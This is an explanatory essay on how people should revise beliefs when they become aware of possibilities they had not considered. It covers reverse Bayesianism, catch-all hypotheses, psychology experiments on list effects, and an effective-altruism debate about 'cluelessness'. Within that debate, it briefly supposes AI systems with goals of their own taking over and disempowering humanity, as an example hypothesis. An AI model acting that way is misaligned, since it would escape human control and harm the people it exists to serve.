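Suppose someone mentions the lawsuit to the buyer before she signs. Her two cells become four. If she thinks a lawsuit is as likely as not and independent of the innovation, she gives each cell a credence of 0.25. Her valuation falls from $110 to $100, so she no longer expects to gain. If the owner hears about the innovation, his valuation rises from $90 to $100, and he has no reason to sell either.

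The usual Bayesian rule for new evidence doesn't cover this change, because she has not ruled out any cells. It leaves open how her old credences should constrain her credences in the new cells.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. They imagine someone wondering what film a cinema is showing. It might be in French or German and might be a thriller or a comedy, which gives four cells. If she realizes that the language might be hard or easy to follow, each cell splits in two. This is growth by *refinement*. If she realizes instead that the film might be a drama, she adds "French drama" and "German drama" to a list that had only seemed complete. This is growth by *expansion*. The buyer's awareness grows by refinement, because a lawsuit is possible with or without an innovation.

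A single decision can both gain new outcomes and have existing ones split. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, describes a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat or keep renting. Her landlord may or may not raise the rent, so there are four outcomes. When she realizes that the landlord might sell, there are six. She then realizes that interest rates might rise, which matters only if she buys, so the three outcomes in which she buys each split in two, making nine in total.

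### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, which several philosophers have also adopted. When a person's awareness grows, the ratios between her old credences should stay the same. Suppose the filmgoer's credence is 0.6 in a thriller and 0.4 in a comedy, and after thinking of dramas she gives them 0.2:

| | Before | After |
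|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Comedy | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Drama | | 0.20 |

A thriller is still one and a half times as likely as a comedy. If she later learns that the film is not a drama, the usual Bayesian rule returns her credences to 0.6 and 0.4, so the new rule works like ordinary updating in reverse. The new rule doesn't determine how much credence she should initially give to dramas.

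The rule can't apply to every pair of propositions, since the ratio of "thriller" to "not a thriller" was 0.6 to 0.4 and is now 0.48 to 0.52. Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict it to pairs of *basic* propositions (simple claims without "not", "and" or "or") that can't both be true.

The rule is stricter when awareness grows by refinement. "Thriller" and "comedy" still cover every possibility, so their credences must still sum to 1, and if the ratio between them stays the same, each credence does too. If the buyer reasons this way, her credence in the innovation stays at 0.5 after she hears about the lawsuit, as in the calculation above.

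### When a new possibility is evidence about old ones

The rule looks natural as long as the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but Steele and Stefánsson give three cases in which it does. In one, a man's partner tells him that she has to work late, and he then sees her going into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not thought of. He now thinks an affair is much less likely relative to the two being just good friends, and he doesn't seem to be making a mistake. If his credences in an affair and in friendship go from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5, their ratio falls from 8 to 0.6.

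Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Einstein's theory later changed how likely physicists thought each possible answer was.

The remaining case is refinement. Suppose the filmgoer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each genre. She then realizes that the language might be hard or easy, and it occurs to her that the cinema's owner is a simple-minded man who would pick an easy film. She now has a credence of 0.8 that the language is easy, and thinks that an easy film is a thriller with probability 0.7 and a hard one with probability 0.3. Her credence in a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 0.5.

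The difference can determine whether the sale happens. Suppose the possible lawsuit is a patent claim by a rival, and the buyer thinks rivals mostly bring such claims against firms that have found something new. She gives the lawsuit a credence of 0.5, and she thinks the innovation has a probability of 0.8 if there is a lawsuit and 0.4 if there isn't. Her credence in the innovation rises to 0.6, so she values a share at 100 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = $102 and still wants to buy at $100. With her old credence in the innovation, she would have been indifferent.

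One defence of reverse Bayesianism is that the filmgoer was careless before, because she already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for this inference, but not the idea that language could be hard or easy. This makes her case hard to separate from logical learning.

Another defence splits the change into two steps. She first adds the new cells and keeps the old ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be odd and spontaneous, because nothing happens to her between the two. But she could be thinking through what her new cells imply, which takes time even without new evidence. Even so, the defence saves the rule only by making it less useful, because the rule would then describe her credences before she had thought about the new possibility,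 not the ones she ought to act on.

They also considered a weaker rule, which keeps the old credences fixed only on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. One of the old possibilities is always true in refinement, so the rule is no weaker there and the filmgoer still breaks it. They left the question open for expansion.

Anna Mahtani found a different problem in 2021, which doesn't depend on evidence. Suppose you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it is Bob and 0.5 that it is the landlord. Since you know of no other tenant, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. By reverse Bayesianism, "the landlord" and "Bob" must stay equally likely, and so must "the landlord" and "a tenant". "Bob"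 and "a tenant" therefore have equal credences, so your credence that the singer is the second tenant has to be 0, which stops you from taking the new possibility seriously.

A defender could apply the rule to "Bob" and not to "a tenant", but would have to explain why one counts and the other doesn't, since both are simple claims. Mahtani, Pettigrew and Joe Roussos have argued that whether reverse Bayesianism holds depends on how one represents the growth in awareness, though they draw different conclusions.

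### Does every list need "something else"?

So far, we have described the filmgoer who thinks of dramas as expanding her list. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that she has refined it, because all awareness growth is refinement. In de Canson's example, someone receives an unopened parcel with a book in it. She thinks of novels and poems but has never heard of short stories. On de Canson's view, she has a third cell from the start, the catch-all "something other than a novel or poems". When she hears about short stories, that cell splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poems" can split into prose poems and poems in verse. In both cases she learns to tell apart things she had lumped together, and none of her old cells disappears.

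The catch-all makes room for later discoveries, but it is also needed for coherence. Anyone who has a credence in "novel or poems" must also have one in its negation, which is the catch-all. That negation is possible because a book can be neither.

A catch-all would also remove Mahtani's conflict. If you had given some credence all along to "a tenant other than Bob", you would never have considered "Bob" and "a tenant" equally likely. But reverse Bayesianism would still fail in the cinema example, because the new distinction there is evidence about the old cells.

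Many philosophers of science have objected that nobody can say how likely a catch-all is, because a physicist can't assess how well the evidence fits all the theories that no one has thought of. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of this question. De Canson replies that people often know something about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If the person who sent the parcel loves experimental literature, the book probably isn't an ordinary novel or a collection of poems. And a physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to expect the current ones to fail too. Some ordinary possibilities are just as hard to judge as a catch-all. For example, someone with no training in physics may have heard of two candidate theories and understand neither.

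That reply shows that a catch-all can have a sensible credence, though not that it always does. In the physicist's case, the record of failed theories might support a high credence in "some other theory", but she could not use it to predict the result of her next experiment.

Steele and Stefánsson also question whether a catch-all makes sense from the agent's point of view. To understand "everything I have not thought of", she would have to grasp the set of all possibilities and remove those on her list, but she has no such set in mind. They therefore let her possibilities consist only of combinations of the basic propositions she is aware of. In *Beyond Uncertainty* they do allow a *subjective* catch-all for someone who suspects she has missed something. It stands for whatever she thinks she may have left out, not for every other way the world could be.

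Leaving out the catch-all also causes a problem. De Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation* that the filmgoer's credence in "thriller or comedy" would have to be 1 if these were her only possibilities. She should then be willing to bet her life that the film is one or the other, just because she can't name a third genre. This is absurd, since she may well believe that there is another genre even if she can't name it. The proposed remedy is to base the agent's possibilities on what she takes to be possible, in the spirit of Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, rather than on what she can put into words. She would then do without a catch-all only if she was convinced that nothing else could happen.

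The two sides still disagree about someone who has forgotten for a moment that dramas exist. Steele and Stefánsson say she has no catch-all unless she suspects she is missing a possibility. De Canson says she has one, because she would not say, if asked, that other genres were impossible. Which description is better depends on its purpose. De Canson's model explains why her bet is a bad one, but predicting whether she will take it requires using the cells she actually has in mind.

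Adding the catch-all "something else" would not have warned the buyer of the shares about the lawsuit, because "innovation" and "no innovation" already cover every possibility. Her mistake was to write down $120 for one cell and $100 for the other, as if only one thing could happen in each. The commuter made the same mistake when she valued a dry day by picturing a calm one. A catch-all would have helped the buyer only if she had listed possible prices instead: $100, $120 and "some other price".

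She would then need a value for that cell as well as a credence. If she gave it a credence of 0.2 and kept the others equally likely, she would pay $100 only if she expected a share to be worth at least $60 on average when the price was something else, because 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = 100. She couldn't tell from her list whether $60 is too high or too low. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the credence in a catch-all on how often the agent has overlooked things before. She could perhaps estimate its value from how much those surprises cost her.

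## Listing the reasons a car will not start

How likely people think "something else" is depends heavily on what the rest of the list contains. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams that engineers draw to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers need these diagrams most when a technology is too new to have much of a record, as nuclear power was then. If they leave out a branch, they may also leave its risk out of their estimate.

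The tree in the experiments showed why a car might fail to start. College students estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by starting trouble were due to each branch. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone was told that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, and each person's estimates had to add up to 100.

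Leaving out a branch doesn't make its problems go away. On a short tree they belong under "all other problems", whose share should grow to match. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | not shown |
| Starting system | 0.195 | not shown | 0.357 |
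| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | not shown | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | not shown |
| Mischief | 0.051 | not shown | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| "Other" if the parts add up | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.611 |

The branches missing from the first short tree had a share of 0.390 on the full tree, so "Other" should have risen by that much. It rose by only 0.062, about a sixth of that. On the second short tree, it should have risen by 0.533 but rose by 0.149.

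The researchers repeated the study with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "other" a share of 0.060. The 16 who saw the first short tree gave it 0.215, when it should have been 0.441. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "other", compared with a sixth for the students, though the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

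In a second study with students, those who saw short trees also judged starting failures less likely overall. So only part of the missing causes' share was added to the listed causes, and the rest was left out of the total.

### Answers that treat the missing causes as impossible

Suppose someone had checked the car and told the students that the starting system and ignition were fine and nobody had tampered with it. By the standard Bayesian rule, they would divide each of the remaining shares by their total, 0.611. The result is very close to what the first short-tree group actually said:

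| Cause | Full-tree answers after ruling out the missing causes | Actual short-tree answers |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Fuel system | 0.316 | 0.309 |
| Engine | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| All other problems | 0.128 | 0.140 |

The students answered almost as if they had evidence against the unmentioned causes. The rule fits less well for the second short tree, where it predicts 0.167 for "other" and people gave 0.227. It does not fit the mechanics' answers, which gave "other" more than twice the predicted 0.097.

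Each student saw one tree and gave numbers that added up to 100, so no single student was incoherent. The conflict appears only when we compare groups. The students had the idea of an ignition fault, and the instructions even mentioned turning a key in the ignition switch. They were more like the commuter who knows about school holidays but hasn't thought of them this morning than the buyer of the shares, who lacked the idea of a lawsuit. To estimate "other" well, a student had to think of what it covered, judge each part and add them up. The adding is easy, so most of the trouble probably came from failing to think of the parts.

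### Judging descriptions instead of events

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, a credence belongs to an event, however someone describes it. In support theory, people judge descriptions, and two descriptions of the same event can get different credences. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

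s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The main assumption is that *unpacking* a description, by naming some of its parts, generally increases its support. Naming the parts may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or make those cases seem more important. Unpacking A therefore raises A's judged probability, and unpacking B lowers it. The judged probabilities of two alternatives still sum to 1, but when people judge several parts of an event separately, the probabilities they give the parts tend to sum to more than the probability they give the whole event.

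In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, people gave an average probability of 58% that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

More detail brought people closer to the truth in this case. In the public health statistics that Slovic and colleagues reprint, disease accounts for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide. Anyone who puts natural causes at 58% puts unnatural causes at 42%, when the true figure is about 8%. But the theory predicts that this estimate would have been even higher, and so less accurate, if the question had split "unnatural causes" into accidents, homicides and suicides.

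### A pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, describe a different source of error. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same credence, an *ignorance prior*, and then adjust too little for what they know. With *n* cells on the list, we can write this as a mixture:

credence in a cell = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × what the evidence supports

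Here *w* is the weight on equal shares. Suppose the commuter's evidence about why trains run late supports 0.60 for signal faults, 0.15 for missing staff, 0.15 for weather and 0.10 for trespassers, and that *w* is one-half. Her credences then depend on whether someone shows her a list of two causes or four:

| Cause | Evidence | List of two | List of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.425 |
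| Staff | 0.15 | | 0.200 |
| Weather | 0.15 | | 0.200 |
| Trespassers | 0.10 | | 0.175 |
| Anything but signals | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.575 |

Her credences are coherent under each list, but using both lists can cost her money. With the short list, she would pay £55 for a ticket worth £100 if the cause is a signal fault. With the long list, she would pay £57.50 for tickets that cover every other cause, so she would spend £112.50 in total to collect £100.

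The short list gives the better answer about signals here, but only because one-half happens to be closer to 0.60 than one-quarter is. If the evidence supported 0.20 for signals, the short list would give 0.35 and the long list 0.225, so the long list would be better.

The pull towards equal shares can't explain the car results alone. A short tree has four cells, so the pull would lower "other" towards 0.25 but never below it. Yet all three groups with short trees gave "other" less than 0.25, even though its parts added up to between 0.441 and 0.611. If these groups counted "other" as a full cell, they must also have underestimated how much the evidence supported it. Support theory predicts this, because nobody had unpacked "all other problems" for them.

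### A model of choice that depends on the list

In 2010 the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin built these ideas into a theory of decisions. Their agent attaches a weight, ν, to every event. When someone presents her with a partition, her credence in each cell is its share of the total weight:

credence in a cell = ν(cell) / (sum of ν over all the cells)

She then maximizes expected utility in the usual way. For any one partition, her choices are indistinguishable from an ordinary Bayesian's. But the weights of a cell's parts need not add up to the weight of the cell.

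Suppose the commuter gives signals a weight of 6 and "anything else" a weight of 4, so her credence in signals is 0.6. If a longer list replaces "anything else" with staff, weather and trespassers, weighted 3, 3 and 2, the total rises from 10 to 14 and her credence in signals falls to 6/14, or about 0.43. If the three new weights had added up to 4, her credence would have stayed at 0.6. An agent whose weights always add up this way has the same credences on every list, so the standard theory is a special case of this one.

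Ahn and Ergin also use the agent's choices to classify events. Roughly, an event is *transparent* if mentioning it does not change what she chooses, and *completely overlooked* if she takes no account of it until the description includes it. For the students with the first short tree, the missing branches were close to completely overlooked.

The model predicts that if two cells appear on both lists, the ratio of their credences should be the same on each, as in reverse Bayesianism. In the car results, the students thought the battery was 1.37 times as likely to be the cause as the fuel system on the full tree, and 1.40 times as likely on the first short tree, which fits well. But the ratio of the starting system to the ignition fell from 1.35 to 1.04 on the second short tree, and the mechanics' ratio of battery to fuel system fell from about 4.3 to 2.1. The small samples may explain some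 of this. A pull towards equal shares would also bring the ratios closer to 1, since it adds the same amount to each listed cause when the list gets shorter.

### Changing the partition with one sentence

The list can affect people even when nobody writes it down. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked in two ways how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the next week. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day suggests two possibilities, "yes" and "no", and a starting probability of 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and a starting probability of 1/7. Participants gave higher probabilities when asked the first question, although the two mean the same thing.

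Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies in 2024 with 603 Americans. The original samples had between 42 and 144 people. The median answers were:

| Event | Two-cell wording | Wording with more cells | Equal-shares answer with more cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 23.75% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title among seven lacrosse teams | 20% | 15% | 14% |
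| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs offered to 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% |

All the differences were in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference was too unreliable to count as support, and the lacrosse difference passed only one of the two main tests. Ding and Feldman judged the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original except for the job offer.

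The bias is also milder than one might expect from the theory. With the two-cell wording, only 19% of people gave Sunday a probability within five percentage points of 50%, while 34% were within five points of 1/7. Many people evidently considered all seven days despite the wording.

One study did not replicate. People chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose more than any other stock in the index. In the original, which used General Motors, 23% took the gamble with the two-cell wording and 11% with the other. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The original researchers paid some participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman used imaginary sums. Ding and Feldman also asked everyone to estimate the chance that each event would happen and the chance that it would not. This could have led people who saw the other wording to think in two cells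 too, which would weaken the effect.

Experiments on choices without probabilities have had mixed results too. In a 2005 study, people picking sweets from several bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls, so the grouping affected which sweets they took. Ding and Feldman report that a 2017 attempt to repeat this with children and adults did not find the effect, but a more recent attempt by Feldman's group did.

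### Whether markets correct the bias

Such errors can persist in markets, even though economists might expect traders to remove them by profiting from wrong prices. This can happen if one group of traders bets on the commuter's list of two causes and another bets on her list of four. If prices match her credences, a ticket that pays £100 on "anything but signals" costs £45 in the first market, and one that pays £100 on signals costs £42.50 in the second. Within each market, the prices add up to £100, so nobody can make a sure profit. Only someone who trades in both can buy these two tickets for £87.50 and be certain of receiving £100.

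In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for the bias in real prices. They found clear evidence of it in a two-hour laboratory market and in an experiment lasting several weeks, in which people traded on basketball and World Cup football results. They also found signs of it in markets for bets on economic statistics and horse races.

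The racing data covered 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001. According to Caltech, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. This would happen if bettors gave some weight to equal shares, in which every horse has the same chance. If that weight were 0.1, they would put the chances of a horse with a 2% chance of winning at 3.8% in a field of five and about 2.6% in a field of twelve.

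Bettors might overrate long shots for other reasons, such as enjoying the prospect of a big win. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialized theory might explain the results of any one of their four studies, but they know of none that explains all four. Their results make it less likely that financial judgments are free of the bias, even though neither of Ding and Feldman's questions about IBM showed it.

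### When a list is evidence

A defender of the students could say that they made no mistake. People who draw up a list usually include the things that matter, and the instructions called the tree's named branches "major deficiencies". A student who trusted the researchers could reasonably infer that no major cause was missing and give "other" a low share. On this view, the groups reached different answers because they had received different evidence.

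This probably explains part of the result. The warning that the list was incomplete doesn't fully rule it out, since an incomplete list can still include every major cause. The explanation is less convincing for the mechanics, who had repaired cars for 15 years and had little reason to think ignition faults were less likely because a psychologist's diagram left them out.

Other experiments leave less room for hints. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. Everyone could see that the digit was arbitrary, so it gave no hint about which family sizes were common. The average estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%.

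Equal shares predict that the two-cell wording will raise estimates for Sunday, because one-half is more than 1/7, and lower them for weekdays, because one-half is less than 5/7. Both happened in the weather questions, with the weekday median falling from 71% to 60%. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day may hint that Sunday is special, which would explain the higher answers, but a similar hint about weekdays should have raised those estimates too.

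### Choosing how long to make the list

Anyone who asks for a probability has to choose a list, or at least a wording that suggests one. People given a short list can overlook causes that they would take seriously if someone named them. Adding branches solves this problem but can distort the answers in another way. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. If the commuter's list split "anything but signals" into 19 causes, giving equal shares a weight of one-half would lower her credence in signals to 0.325, although her evidence would still support 0.60.

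One remedy is to give the same person both lists. A student who had filled in the full tree and a short one could see that her two figures for "other" were inconsistent and ask which causes she had left out. Comparing the figures takes one addition when the longer list has seven branches, but with many overlapping lists she would have to check far more sums, and she could still miss a cause that was on none of them.

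## Choosing a charity when important consequences may be missing

The commuter wants to give £1,000 to charity, and she cares equally about everyone the money might affect, however far away or far in the future. She likes a campaign that persuades people to give up beef, but someone points out that many of them will eat chicken instead. Suppose a kilogram of beef takes 2 days of a cow's life on a farm, and the half-kilogram of chicken that replaces it takes 10 days of chickens' lives. The campaign then adds 8 days of animals' lives on farms for every kilogram of beef it prevents, so it does harm if a day there is equally bad for a cow and a chicken.

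She may wonder how many other facts like this she has missed. In 2025 and 2026, members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, argued about whether such doubts leave a donor any reason to prefer one charity to another.

### Three premises

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that they don't, as long as her reason has to be an impartial comparison of all the consequences. The argument has three premises:

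1. *Normative*: to prefer charity A to charity B on these grounds, she must in some sense expect that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A is not enough.
2. *Conceptual*: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting that verdict to favour A, to favour B or to call them equal.
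3. *Empirical*: her understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

So she has no impartial reason to prefer one action over another. She can still have other kinds of reasons, such as compassion or a rule against dishonesty.

Much of the dispute is about the third premise. DiGiovanni supports it with a "pessimistic induction", arguing that people who tried to do good on a large scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their verdict, so there are probably more to discover.

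### From coarse hypotheses to a range of values

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) explains how to value an action when the hypotheses are coarse. The commuter lists every hypothesis she is aware of, adds a catch-all, and splits each hypothesis into more specific versions. For example, "AI systems with goals of their own take over" might mean that they fill the reachable universe with paper clips, or that they leave humans 1% of it. She gives each version a value, but she can't say exactly how likely it is. One reasonable weighting might be 80% to 20%, and another 20% to 80%. If the versions are worth 0 and 10, the hypothesis is worth 2 on the first weighting and 8 on the second.

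She calculates the expected value of each charity on every weighting she finds reasonable. One charity is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on all of them. Here is an example with two weightings:

| | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 8 | −5 |
| Charity B | 2 | 1 |
| Charity C | 7 | −6 |

A is better than C because it is worth 1 more on each weighting, even though their ranges overlap almost completely. A and B are *incomparable*, not equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to A would make it the better choice. But adding 1 to each of A's values gives 9 and −4, and she still can't rank it against B.

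Dividing the possibilities more finely might narrow the ranges, but it would give her more to work out. DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. Its value depends on how hard it is to tell whether an AI system is sentient, how much sympathy people have for such systems and how cooperative the systems are. Ten yes/no features would give 1,024 categories, so a bounded agent can consider only a few. Even then, the features don't settle whether preventing cruelty to AI systems would outweigh the risk of losing control of them, and each category needs its own catch-all.

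She also has little idea how to value the main catch-all. The considerations that occur to her aren't a random sample, since they depend on her interests, her conversations and perhaps her eagerness to act. She can't assume that the good and bad consequences she has missed cancel out, either. Discovering a new risk should change her view of what else she is missing, but it is unclear by how much.

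DiGiovanni applies the method to research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. The estimates of its effect on the chance that AI systems disempower humanity range from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1, which could happen if the research made companies complacent. DiGiovanni says the numbers are invented, and the point is that nobody has good reason to pick a narrower range. The research is good under some combinations of estimates and harmful under others.

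### What the argument doesn't claim

From 17 to 23 August 2026, the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, hosted a debate about the argument. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the entries and a reply that DiGiovanni posted on 1 September to clear up misunderstandings.

Under the normative premise, the commuter doesn't have to know what her idealized self would conclude. If, for every *x*, she has exactly as much reason to expect a value of *x* as of −*x*, she should expect 0. The balance of her reasons has to favour A, so having some impartial reasons to give to A isn't enough.

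DiGiovanni's argument relies on more than the mere possibility that a gift might backfire. She claims that there are weighty considerations on both sides that she has only vaguely conceived of, and that her information about them is ambiguous. Ignoring everything she has never thought of would therefore not be enough, because the hypotheses she does have are still too coarse.

Giving to charity differs from eating a sandwich only in degree. A sandwich could also have effects she has never thought of, but she understands eating well enough to be sure it almost certainly won't kill her. So the dispute depends partly on how much she is unaware of, which a reply by Ben West tries to measure.

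### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that the commuter often lacks computation. The commuter may have known for years that people who give up beef partly replace it with smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on farms for each calorie they provide. She just hadn't put the two together. Her change of mind is therefore logical learning, like Einstein's discovery about Mercury.

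Let *v* be her current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let V* be the estimate she would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that a rational bounded agent can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower her estimate. If she expects an hour's thought to lower it from 10 to 8 on average, she should lower it to 8 now. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a *martingale*. West compares it to logical induction, whose prices no fast trader can exploit.

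Real people don't always meet this condition. In the experiments on why a car won't start, students would predictably have given "all other problems" a larger share if someone had listed what it covered. Someone who knows about this bias can correct for it, but only if she notices it.

West measures unawareness by R, the expected sum of the squared changes still to come in the estimate. Suppose two considerations remain. The first is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by 3, and the second by 4, whichever way the first one went. Then R = 9 + 16 = 25. Because she can't predict the second change from the first, R is also the variance of V* around *v*, the average squared distance between her current estimate, *v*, and the one she would reach by reflection, V*.

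### A limit on the chance of a reversal

If *v* is positive, her verdict reverses when V* is negative. West uses a standard result, Cantelli's inequality, to limit how likely this is:

P(sign flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

The proof is short:

1. Take any number *t* that is at least 0. If V* is 0 or less, then (v − V* + t)² is at least (v + t)².
2. The average value of (v − V* + t)² is R + t², so the chance that V* is 0 or less is at most (R + t²)/(v + t)².
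3. This is smallest when t = R/v, which gives the formula above.

With v = 10 and R = 25, the best choice of *t* is 2.5, and the limit is 31.25/156.25, or 20%. The last column below shows the actual chance if V* follows a normal distribution, or bell curve:

| v | R | Upper limit | Chance with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.8% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 25 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 16% |
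| 10 | 400 | 80% | 31% |

The limit is cautious because it has to hold for every distribution with the same *v* and R. With the two changes of 3 and 4, the estimate can't fall below 3, so a reversal is impossible. But if V* has a 20% chance of being 0 and an 80% chance of being 12.5, its average is also 10 and its variance is also 25, so nobody could prove a better limit from *v* and R alone.

### Estimating R from past changes of mind

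The inequality is a theorem, but R has to be estimated. West uses the pessimistic induction to estimate it, reasoning that the more her mind has changed so far, the more she should expect it to change again. She suggests a "stick-breaking" model, in which each new consideration accounts for a share of the movement that remains, like a piece snapped off a stick.

In a simple version, the squared changes halve each time. If the first four are 64, 32, 16 and 8, all the later ones add up to 8. With v = 10, the chance of a reversal is then at most 7.4%. But if the squared changes are actually 64 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the first four are 64, 32, 21.3 and 16, which is not so different, yet the rest add up to infinity. There is then no finite R, and the formula gives no useful limit. She could hardly tell which pattern she is in from four changes of mind, each partly due to chance.

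In West's illustration, the sixth step brings an unexpectedly large change, and the estimate of R then rises. So the method adjusts for surprises, but only after they happen. West also admits that if she woke up every day to a new consideration that wildly changed her estimate, nothing would guarantee a small limit.

DiGiovanni could add that R should be a range, like everything else. If any R from 5 to 400 seems reasonable, the limit lies anywhere from 4.8% to 80%. West still sees this as progress, because some values of *v* and R justify acting and others don't. But the theorem also assumes a single *v*, and if her estimate runs from −5 to 10, it is unclear which charity she should favour in the first place.

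### Whether the big considerations come first

West's method works best if large considerations tend to occur to people before small ones. Someone choosing between two research projects thinks first about how long each would take and how useful the results would be. She might ask only much later which one her friend Bob would find cooler. But Bob could turn out to be an influential politician in five years, which would make his opinion the most important consideration. West accepts this, and claims only that she can predict what will matter in her own judgment.

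If that is right, someone who has thought hard about a question should rarely notice later a decisive point that follows from facts she already had. In July 2026 West asked other members of the movement for clear examples, in *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*. DiGiovanni offered the example of people replacing beef with smaller animals. West recalled coming across that point early on, probably in a 2007 post, and thought people had known about the risk but misjudged it. West also found that discussions in the movement were mostly more precise versions of those from 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people had been only *coarsely* aware of such risks, knowing that a campaign might backfire but not how, and so had given them too little weight.

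Another participant thought a young movement was the wrong place to look. People developed gunpowder while searching for eternal life, and could hardly have foreseen modern war. DiGiovanni has used a similar example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, about people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without realizing how much science would matter. West thinks historical influences usually fade more than such stories suggest, but agrees that a shortage of past reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

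This evidence is weak on both sides. The medieval examples depend largely on facts that nobody had discovered yet, so they don't show that people overlook what they could have worked out. The movement's record is short and can't include considerations that everyone is still missing.

### When a chess engine stops thinking

Chess is a convenient test because anyone who knows the rules and the position could, with unlimited computation, work out the consequences of every move. Even a strong chess program has to stop searching at some point. Stockfish searches in rounds, each deeper than the last, and West points out that it searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In West's example, the best move changes in round 16, so the program extends its search. In round 18 it switches back to the earlier move, which remains its choice through round 20, and it plays that move.

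One version of the program keeps a running count of these changes and halves it before each new round. When it runs as a single process, it multiplies its planned thinking time by about 0.99 + 1.85 × count. Right after one change, the factor is 2.84. If there are no more changes, it falls to 1.92, 1.46 and 1.22 over the next three rounds. The thinking time also depends on other factors, including whether the position has started to look worse. This is similar in spirit to West's proposal, but it doesn't apply the theorem, because the program never calculates R or the chance of a reversal.

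Pedro Afonso objected that chess is a poor comparison. Engines evaluate positions well because their developers trained them on a vast number of games, so a new position usually resembles ones they have handled before. They can fail badly when it doesn't, and nobody can assume that the future will resemble the past in this way. West replied that the inequality holds without this assumption, but conceded that the estimate of R depends on it.

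The history of the stopping rule supports Afonso. NCM, a website that tests new versions of Stockfish, keeps the developers' notes on each change. According to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20200916-1856* (2020), a new evaluation method gave steadier scores than the old one, so a developer doubled the weight given to changes in the best move. NCM's *Simplify time management a bit* describes a change that lets the program save time once its best move has stayed the same for ten rounds. The developers could test such changes by having the program play games, and NCM plays 20,000 with each version. The commuter has no such results for gifts whose most important effects may be centuries away.

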